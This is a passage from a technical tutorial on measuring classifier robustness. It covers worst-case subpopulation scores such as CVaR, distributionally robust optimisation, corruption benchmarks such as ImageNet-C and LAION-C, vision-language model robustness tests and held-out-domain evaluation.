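| 0.8 | Worst four | (28 + 10 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 12% |
| 1.0 | Everything | 10% |

The other formula gives the same results. At α = 0.4, the threshold η is 10%, only the worst stratum exceeds it, and CVaR is 10 + (0.2 × 18) / 0.4 = 19%. When α falls between two rows, the worst subpopulation includes only part of one stratum. At α = 0.3, it consists of the worst stratum and half of the next, and its error rate is 22%.

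Choosing α in advance can be difficult. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest fixing the highest acceptable loss instead and reporting α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is acceptable. If an error rate of 19% is acceptable here, α* is 0.4, so every subpopulation formed from the strata that contains at least 40% of the data has an error rate of 19% or less. If only 15% is acceptable, α* rises to about 0.58. A smaller α* is better, because the loss is then acceptable even on smaller subpopulations. If α* is above 0.5, the loss can be unacceptable on a subpopulation that contains most of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia call α* a certificate of robustness, but it is estimated from a sample and covers only subpopulations defined by the chosen attributes, in this case brightness.

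### When the worst case adds nothing

It may seem better to drop the strata and take the worst fraction α of individual photographs, which would cover every conceivable group. With error counted as 0 or 1, this removes all the extra information. The worst fraction α includes the misclassified photographs first. If they make up less than α of the data, the rest of the subpopulation consists of correctly classified ones. If they make up α or more, the whole subpopulation is wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, express this as

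CVaR_α = min(1, average error / α).

Average error is the only property of the model in the formula, so the formula ranks models as average error does, apart from ties at 1. The next table compares the classifier from the example (A) with two others on the same five strata, with α = 0.2 for all worst cases.

| Classifier | Errors by stratum | Average error | CVaR over strata | CVaR over single photographs |
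|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 10, 28% | 10% | 28% | 50% |
| B | 10% in each | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 45% | 9% | 45% | 45% |

CVaR over single photographs can't distinguish A from B, and it ranks C best even though C gets almost half of one stratum wrong. The figures are alarming enough that CVaR can seem like a strict test, and a reader who doesn't know the formula might take 50% as evidence of a failing subgroup.

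Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved the corresponding result for divergence balls. A model whose worst-case error is below 1 has a lower worst-case error than another model exactly when it has a lower average error. With the Pearson divergence and δ = 0.5, for example, every classifier with an average error of 10% has a worst-case error of 31%, and an average error of 5% always gives a worst-case error of 20%. A developer who used this worst-case error to choose hyperparameters would therefore select the settings with the lowest average error.

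Other risk measures have the same problem as these two scores. Zero-one loss takes only two values, so the error rate determines its whole distribution. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that a model with the lowest average error is therefore also optimal under quantiles of the loss, exponentially weighted averages and several other families of risk measures.

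These results don't apply directly to training, which uses a smooth loss, but Hu and colleagues found a similar difficulty there. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, training against a divergence ball can give the classifier that is best for the original training distribution. For practical models with a single output, they showed that any point where such training settles is also one where ordinary training would settle with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as wrongly labelled images, without necessarily making its error rate more robust.

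Zhai and colleagues got around the formula by letting the classifier choose its answer at random. Suppose five models each have 90% accuracy and at least four of them are right on every example. A system that picks one of the five at random for each input also has an average accuracy of 90%, but its chance of error on each example is at most 20%, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2 instead of 1. This is an improvement if the goal is to reduce expected error per example. In this case, though, a majority vote of the five models would always be right, so a developer would have no reason to choose at random.

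### Reweighting categories instead of examples

Hu and colleagues traced the problem to the freedom to give every example its own weight. Their remedy is to sort the data into categories and allow only the categories' shares to change, so all examples in a category have the same weight. The user supplies the categories, which may be classes, subclasses, or the times and places of collection. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate δ, the worst-case error is

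average error + √δ × √(Σ_z p_z (R_z − R)²),

where p_z is the share of category z, R_z is its error rate and R is the average error. The second term is √δ times the standard deviation of error rates across categories, so it is zero for a model that does equally well on all of them. With δ = 0.5 and the five strata as categories, the score is 16.6% for classifier A, 10% for B and 21.7% for C. C is now last, as it should be for anyone worried about a change in brightness.

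Unlike worst-group accuracy, this score takes every category into account, and δ sets how much differences between categories count relative to average error. The score is harder to interpret, since few people could say whether their data will shift by a Pearson divergence of 0.5. The group-mixture set allows any change in the categories' shares.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with the classes as categories, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and δ = 0.5. On Adult, a set of census records, ordinary training gave an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Training against single-example weights changed each figure by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training against category weights lowered the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the average to 18.7%. On Satimage, a set of satellite data, category weights raised the average error from 25.2%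 to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged at about 39.5%.

### Estimating the worst case over chosen attributes

Sorting data into a few strata doesn't work well with many attributes, or with continuous ones such as age. Li, Namkoong and Xia replace the strata with a prediction of how much loss to expect from each example. The tester first chooses the attributes Z over which performance should be uniform, such as age, race and medical history. The quantity to average is the conditional risk

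μ(Z) = E[loss | Z],

the average loss among all examples with the same value of Z. The worst-case score W_α is the CVaR of μ(Z). Averaging within each value of Z keeps the score from simply collecting individual mistakes.

Nobody observes μ(Z). Each test example supplies one loss, which may be high because its kind of input is hard or because of bad luck. The procedure therefore estimates μ before it looks for the tail:

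1. Split the test data into K parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a model that predicts the loss from Z, for instance with boosted decision trees. Find the threshold above which a fraction α of its predictions lie.
3. On the part set aside, compute the average of the highest fraction α of the predictions.
4. Correct this average. Take the examples whose predictions exceed the threshold, subtract the predicted from the observed loss for each, add up the differences and divide by α times the number of examples in the part.
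5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn and average the K results.

The fourth step removes most of the bias from imperfect predictions. Suppose the fitted model in the brightness example is too cautious and predicts error rates of 4%, 5%, 7%, 11% and 21%. Its predictions for the worst 40% average 16%, but the observed error rate there is 19%, so the correction adds three points. The corrected score is roughly the observed loss on the examples that the model predicted to be worst. The procedure selects and measures on different examples, as does the remedy of choosing the worst group on half the data and measuring it on the other half.

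If the model selects the wrong examples, the estimate tends to be too low, because no subpopulation of size α has a higher average loss than the true worst one. Mistakes near the threshold matter little, since the examples there have similar expected losses. Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the usual 95% confidence interval around the estimate is valid if the predictions are accurate enough and the sample is large. They also simulated a case where the relation between input and label reversed for the 5% of inputs with the highest values of one attribute. The estimates approached the true worst-case loss of 0.647 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000.

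Estimating the score reliably at small α takes a lot of data. With 1,000 test examples and α = 0.05, the score depends mainly on about 50 of them. Occasional very high losses make the estimate even less reliable. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) studies a simpler setting, CVaR over single examples, and constructs cases where replacing one example changes which of two models has the lower CVaR. Error rates are less vulnerable than cross-entropy because each mistake counts for at most 1.

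The choice of Z determines how strict the test is. If Z is region alone, the score covers changes in the mix of regions. If Z contains the complete input and the label, every example may be its own group, and the score is again CVaR over single examples. With zero-one loss, leaving out the label doesn't always prevent this. In Waterbirds, a photograph fully determines the kind of bird, so if Z is the whole photograph, μ(Z) is either 0 or 1 and the score is again min(1, error / α). A fitted model of μ would smooth these values, but the score would then reflect the smoothing as well as the classifier. Attributes that many photographs share, such as location or camera, are better choices of Z for testing an image classifier.

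### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li, Namkoong and Xia applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. The data covered the demographics, genetic markers and medical history of 4,788 patients. Four kinds of model predicted the square root of the dose: linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), boosted trees and random forests. Earlier work had found that the linear model did as well as more complex ones on average, but it could still have done worse on small groups.

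The researchers used the entire input as Z. Patients with the same recorded attributes can still need different doses, so this doesn't reduce the score to single examples as it would with photographs. They considered α down to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The linear model matched the others at every group size, so a hospital would lose little by using the simplest one. All four models did badly on the worst groups, with a loss up to six times the average at α = 5%. The loss is squared error, so a sixfold increase means a typical error about two and a half times as large.

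The second experiment used FMoW, the satellite images introduced earlier, labelled with 62 types of building or land use. The 11,483 validation images came from the same period as the training data, up to 2013, and the 22,108 test images came from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared four networks with similar validation accuracy. DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way. DenseNet IRM had an extra penalty meant to favour features that work equally well in every domain. CLIP WiSE-FT averaged the weights of the original CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, and a retrained version.

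| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

A developer choosing by average validation loss would have picked DenseNet IRM. CLIP had a better W_α on the same validation images, by a margin that grew as α became smaller. Z was the images' metadata, such as location, region and cloud cover, with and without the true label. CLIP also did best on the later images, which were not used to compute W_α. It led both overall and in Africa, where every model had its lowest accuracy.

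This is one success in a comparison of four models, and the winner had far more pretraining than the others. The score used cross-entropy instead of the error rate, so part of CLIP's advantage may be better calibration. In Africa, DenseNet ERM had higher accuracy than DenseNet IRM but also higher loss, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The later images may also differ from the earlier ones in ways that no reweighting of the validation set can reproduce. W_α provides no guarantee under such changes, even if it happens to favour models that perform well under them.

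### Implausible distributions

Critics often object that DRO's uncertainty sets contain distributions that will never occur, which makes the worst case irrelevant. Sagawa and colleagues chose mixtures of known groups partly for this reason. They warn that training against a broad divergence ball can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible data. Li, Namkoong and Xia add that researchers often choose the sets for mathematical convenience, and that the results are hard to interpret. For example, a doctor can understand a worst case over "any fifth of the patients" but not one over a divergence of 0.5.

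Early sets were especially open to this objection because they contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, and very different distributions can share both. A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 belongs to the same set as a coin toss between −1 and 1, even if thousands of observations have ruled out the coin toss. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this is why researchers turned to divergence and Wasserstein balls, which have an adjustable radius. A radius of zero leaves only the observed distribution, and the radius can shrink as data accumulate.

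Shrinking the radius makes sense when the uncertainty comes from a small sample. It doesn't help a tester who expects the population itself to change, because more data from the old population can't show how different the new one will be. That tester has to restrict the kind of change as well as its size.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the mix of inputs change but keep the relation between input and label fixed. Suppose that 90% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a classifier always answers "ill" for them. It is wrong for 10%, and no classifier that sees only the symptoms could do better. A worst case over single examples can consist of just the healthy patients, where the error is 100%. The symptoms don't distinguish these patients from the others, and such a group would recur in new data only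 by chance. If only the mix of symptoms can change, the error rate for patients with these symptoms stays at 10%. The worst case over inputs is never higher than the worst case over single examples, and the two are equal when the input fully determines the label.

Duchi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may allow too much change or too little. If it allows too much, the tester can restrict the change to a few variables, such as the country where a photograph was taken. It may allow too little when the data omit relevant variables. For example, data used to predict reoffending may leave out income and neighbourhood, which can differ among people charged with the same crime. The relation between the recorded input and the label can then differ between racial groups, and the true worst case may lie outside the set. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to cover a limited amount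 of such hidden variation, but this makes the bound looser again.

Another defence comes from finance. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- Higher losses never lower the risk.
- Adding a fixed loss raises the risk by the same amount.
- Multiplying all losses by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of a blend of two sets of losses is at most the same blend of their risks.

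Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure equals the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Anyone who accepts the four conditions is therefore already using an uncertainty set, even if they haven't written it down. This theorem counters the objection that worst cases are arbitrary in principle, but it doesn't determine which set to use, so a particular set can still be unrealistic. Milder scores can also be coherent, such as an equal blend of average error and CVaR at α = 0.4, which is (10 + 19) / 2 = 14.5% for the classifier with five strata.

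Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, repeat the warning that a larger set can make a model too pessimistic, but they consider mixtures of known groups too narrow. Their method trains a separate final layer for each training environment and takes the worst case over every pairing of a layer with an environment. This set is larger than the set of group mixtures, but they can measure every loss in it on real data.

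The objection is strongest when the tester reads a worst-case figure as a forecast. An unlikely worst case can still be useful for comparing two models, as long as the set doesn't reduce the comparison to average error.

### Changes within the smallest group

A narrow set has the opposite weakness. Group mixtures allow the proportions of the groups to change but keep each group's contents fixed. This assumption is least safe for the smallest group, because a few dozen training images can hardly represent everything that belongs to it.

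In a 2025 study, Jo, Kim and Chae tested what happens when the assumption fails, by changing only the smallest group. One test was the glasses experiment on CelebA's blond men described earlier. Another used CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, and rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four existing methods that all use group labels, and for the researchers' own method. LISA trains on blends of images, and DFR retrains only the last layer on data with equal groups.

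| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | CMNIST, original | CMNIST, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 42.9% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 28.0% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.4% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, all four existing methods lost about 29 to 35 points of worst-group accuracy. PDE had the highest score on the original data and fell the furthest. Average accuracy did not reflect these losses. For group DRO, it went from 92.6% to 92.4%. On the harder version of Waterbirds described earlier, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by only 2.4 points once both versions had corrected labels.

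The size of the fall on CelebA is uncertain. Few blond men in the collection wear glasses, so the score is probably based on a small number of photographs, which are the same for every method. Glasses may also make these photographs harder for any model, even one trained on similar examples. Still, a fall of 30 points makes it hard to treat 89.3% as the minimum accuracy for blond men in general.

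The researchers' own method uses a hierarchical uncertainty set, in which the groups can appear in any proportions, as in group DRO, and each group's distribution can also move within a Wasserstein ball. They measure distance between features in the network's second-to-last layer and don't allow labels to change. The ball's radius for a group with n_g training images is ε/√n_g, so on Waterbirds the smallest group may move almost eight times as far as the largest. During training, the algorithm shifts each example's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the network to reduce the loss on the shifted features. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the changed CelebA data to 72.1%, 18 points below its score on the original data.

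A tester can check for the same weakness by splitting the worst group by another recorded attribute, such as glasses or species, and comparing accuracy on subgroups that were common in training with accuracy on those that were rare or absent. The subgroups will often be too small to compare without more photographs.

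## Measuring accuracy on noisy and corrupted inputs

When photographs taken in poor conditions are scarce, a tester can add noise, blur, fog or compression to clean ones and score the model against the original labels. The method needs no new annotation. Every damaged image also has a clean twin, so any change in accuracy must come from the damage. (Researchers also use "noise" for wrong labels in training data, which is a separate problem.)

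### How ImageNet-C works

Most tests of accuracy on noisy and corrupted inputs follow the design of ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
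| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes in five severities, which gives 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Many of the effects imitate damage with a physical cause. Gaussian noise, for example, resembles the noise in low-light photographs, and impulse noise resembles the effect of bit errors. The program also varies the damage between images, so no two photographs have the same fog.

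Developers are not allowed to train on the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others for tuning a model: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

The quantity they want to estimate is the model's average accuracy over corruptions c drawn from a distribution C:

E_{c∼C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)].

Ideally, C would reflect how often each corruption occurs in use. ImageNet-C gives all 15 types equal weight, so someone who runs indoor cameras, whose images never contain frost or snow, should compute a different average.

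Scoring a corrupted image against its original label is only fair if the object is still recognisable. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object completely.

### Corruption error and its relative version

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. If E_{s,c} is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

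CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E^{AlexNet}_{s,c},

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. Suppose a model has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% on fog, and the baseline's five error rates add up to 400 points. The model's corruption error is then 250 / 400 = 62.5%.

The relative version subtracts the error rate on clean images first:

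relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} − E^{AlexNet}_clean).

If the model's clean error is 20% and the baseline's is 40%, the relative corruption error is (250 − 100) / (400 − 200) = 75%. The model makes 62.5% as many errors as the baseline on foggy images, but fog raises its error rate 75% as much as it raises the baseline's.

The two scores can rank networks differently:

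| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |

ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than ResNet-18 but a higher relative mCE, because relative mCE measures how much error rises from its level on clean images. Under elastic distortion, for example, ResNet-50's average error is about 55% and ResNet-18's is 58%, but ResNet-50's error rises more because its clean error is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had hardly changed. DenseNet-121 was an exception, with a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE.

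Relative mCE can mislead because it divides a model's accuracy loss on each corruption by AlexNet's loss on the same corruption. AlexNet loses 13 points to brightness and 45 to Gaussian noise, so an extra point lost to brightness raises a model's relative mCE about three and a half times as much as an extra point lost to Gaussian noise.

### How the baseline changes a ranking

The choice of baseline can change which of two models scores better, although any baseline gives a usable score. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that even a baseline that gets every image wrong can be used. The next table combines two invented models with AlexNet's real error rates on two corruptions.

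| | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Model A, error | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model B, error | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| Model A, corruption error | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| Model B, corruption error | 56.4% | 67.3% | 61.8% |

Model B makes fewer errors overall, but Model A has the lower mCE because dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a point of error on brightness count 1.6 times as much as a point on noise. If the baseline got everything wrong, both corruptions would count equally and Model B would have the lower mCE. A tester who reports mCE should therefore report the plain error rates too.

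### The worst corruption and the severity curve

Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50's raw error rates, and therefore its accuracy on each corruption type. That accuracy averages about 39% and ranges from 68% on brightness to 23% on impulse noise. Its corruption error is highest on frosted-glass blur, though, because AlexNet did worse on impulse noise than on the blur. The lowest raw accuracy, like worst-group accuracy, identifies the condition in which a model fails most often.

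Averaging over severities also hides how much accuracy differs between them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested a large vision transformer on distortions they designed. The table gives the model's accuracy on four of these distortions at each severity. Random guessing among the 16 classes would score about 6%.

| Distortion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
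| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% | 88.1% |
| Glitched | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% | 69.7% |
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 51.3% |
| Mosaic | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 45.1% |

On average, the mosaic lowers accuracy more than the vertical lines do, but it lowers accuracy less at the two mildest levels. Accuracy on the checkerboard averages 88% but falls by 34 points between the last two severity levels. An operator needs to know the accuracy at the severity they expect, which can't be read from a single average.

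The same severity level can also be harder for one corruption than for another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults to four corruptions from ImageNet-C. One of the new faults, pixel dropout, deletes 1, 3, 7, 13 or 22% of the pixels at severities 1 to 5. The researchers calibrated the levels with measures of image similarity before testing any model, but at severity 5 the new faults were still often harsher than the older corruptions. They compare severities only within one type of corruption.

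### Why ImageNet-C has aged

ImageNet-C was meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions absent from its training data. Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of images to the training set, undermines this even when developers exclude the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on small photographs with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur. The networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did far better on motion blur than one trained on clean images. The augmentation program sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like blur.

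To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation t by f(t), the average change it makes to a network's features. The distance from a set of augmentations to a corruption is

d = min over augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where the average runs over random versions c of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn from. The researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally meant fewer errors.

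ImageNet-C-bar measures accuracy on ten corruptions, chosen from 30 new ones because they were the least like those in ImageNet-C. Their severities are set so that an ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally accurate on both tests.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
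| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. Its advantage of almost nine points shrinks to one on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes many simple transformations, keeps more than half of its advantage, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C carries over to other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out whole types of corruption for the final test and choosing ones unlike those used in development. They consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. Some researchers now test on several suites. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a set of 12 corruptions based on 3D effects.

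Training on web images causes the same problem without deliberate augmentation. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge web collection used to train many vision models, and easily found photographs with the noise, blur, weather and compression effects of ImageNet-C. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives some evidence that such exposure matters. SynCLR, trained on computer-generated images, correctly classified 80.5% of clean test images and 43.2% of those with shot noise. MoCo v3, trained on real photographs, scored lower on the clean images (76.7%) but much higher on the noisy ones (57.1%). The paper attributes the gap on noisy images to common corruptions that appear in real photographs but not in generated ones, although the models also differ in other ways.

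A blur test still measures how well a model handles blur if the model has seen blurred images before, since it will be just as accurate on them in use. The score becomes misleading when a developer cites it as evidence that the model can handle unforeseen conditions.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues tried to build a test that would be new even to models trained on the web. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 images in each. Six distortions at five severities give 131,040 test images:

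- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

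The study tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
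| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average of all six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

LAION-C separates models that look similar on clean images. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, leads ResNet-50 by nine points on ordinary ImageNet and by 48 on LAION-C. The best models also beat the best people overall, reversing results from a few years earlier.

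In the human comparison, each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines results from different people. The models' biggest leads are on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. Stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on severity, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify the object from the remaining background. A high score on stickers may therefore reflect the same reliance on the background that makes a network fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

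Low scores could also mean that the distortions leave too little of the image to recognise. To check, the researchers retrained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the images contain enough information. The experiment also shows that LAION-C would quickly lose its value if its distortions were included in training data.

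There is weaker evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Li and colleagues argue this partly from LAION-C's difficulty, but a test can be hard even if its images resemble web data. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of a network's features on two sets of images, provides better evidence. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

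### Vision-language models in 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It applied 49 effects to the images, most at three severities, for 133 settings in all. The main results cover nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Answering MMBench questions depends heavily on what is in the picture, while MMMU-Pro questions depend heavily on specialist knowledge and reasoning.

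On MMBench, the nine models had clean accuracies of 85% to 91%. Averaged over all 133 settings, accuracy dropped by only about 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The worst single setting lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points, so the average alone greatly understates how much image damage can affect these models. Strong upsampling, which resizes the image, and elastic distortion were the most harmful.

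How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Mild glass blur also lowered accuracy more than strong glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that effects that displace nearby pixels disrupt the small patches into which these models divide an image, whereas noise and brightness changes leave the layout intact.

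They also propose dividing the drop in accuracy by the model's visual gain, which is its clean accuracy minus its accuracy with no image. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro may mean only that the model was hardly using the image. On MMBench, the drop from strong upsampling was 66% of the visual gain.

Some of the other figures are less reliable. Turning images upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1, but these changes can make the original answer wrong if the question is about position or colour. On MMMU-Pro, the largest drop for either Molmo model was 5.6 points. With 532 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 31% is two points, so the largest of 133 drops could reach that size mostly by chance.

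### Synthetic and natural damage

Testing a model in artificial fog is useful to a carmaker only if the results predict its performance in real fog. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary driving images. The test images were Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

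| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each model's score on its worst synthetic corruption tracked its performance in the real conditions slightly better than its average score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, but that seems too generous for individual conditions. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so a tester can't assume that a corruption is the best predictor for the condition it is named after. Even the overall correlation leaves about 40% of the variation between models unexplained, and part of the correlation may arise because better models do better on everything. The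 correlation also doesn't show how accurate a model will be in real fog.

Earlier studies disagreed on whether accuracy gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the network represents the two kinds of corruption similarly, and that the studies may have disagreed because their datasets differed in how similar the two kinds were.

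Some natural flaws have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) labels the flaws in 39,181 photographs that blind people took with a phone app to get descriptions from sighted helpers. These flaws arose in ordinary use, because the photographers could not check their pictures. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) examines such photographs for unusual framing, blur, rotation, blocked views and poor exposure. One picture can have several of these flaws and has no clean version for comparison, so the paper uses a statistical model to separate the effect of each flaw. This method can't fully rule out the influence of other differences. For instance, the blurred pictures may also tend to show harder objects.

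### Corrupted speech

The same design works for other kinds of input. For language models, the nearest equivalent is rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. In speech recognition, *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) mixes recordings with random noise or everyday background sounds and keeps the original transcript as the correct answer. It scales the noise to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels:

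SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise).

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power. Other tests change the speed and pitch of the voice or add echo, with severity set by how long a sound takes to die away in the room. Decibels and echo times are physical quantities, so an engineer can measure them in a real car or call centre and read the model's expected error rate from the matching point on the severity curve, which isn't possible with the numbered severities of ImageNet-C.

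## Measuring accuracy on data from new sources

A corruption test changes one property of an image at a time. Images from a new hospital can differ in patients, scanners and stains at once, and nobody can generate that combination from the old hospitals' images. Testers therefore hold out every example from some sources, train on the others and measure accuracy on the held-out sources. Researchers call each source a domain, which can be a hospital, a camera, a region, a time period or a style of image, such as sketches.

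The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what will be new when people use the model. A company that plans to sell to new hospitals should hold out hospitals. One that will serve the same hospitals for years should hold out the latest period.
2. Assign each domain as a whole to training, validation or testing.
3. Train on the training domains, keeping back some of their examples.
4. Measure out-of-distribution accuracy on the test domains and in-distribution accuracy on the examples kept back.

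### ImageNetV2: the same recipe again

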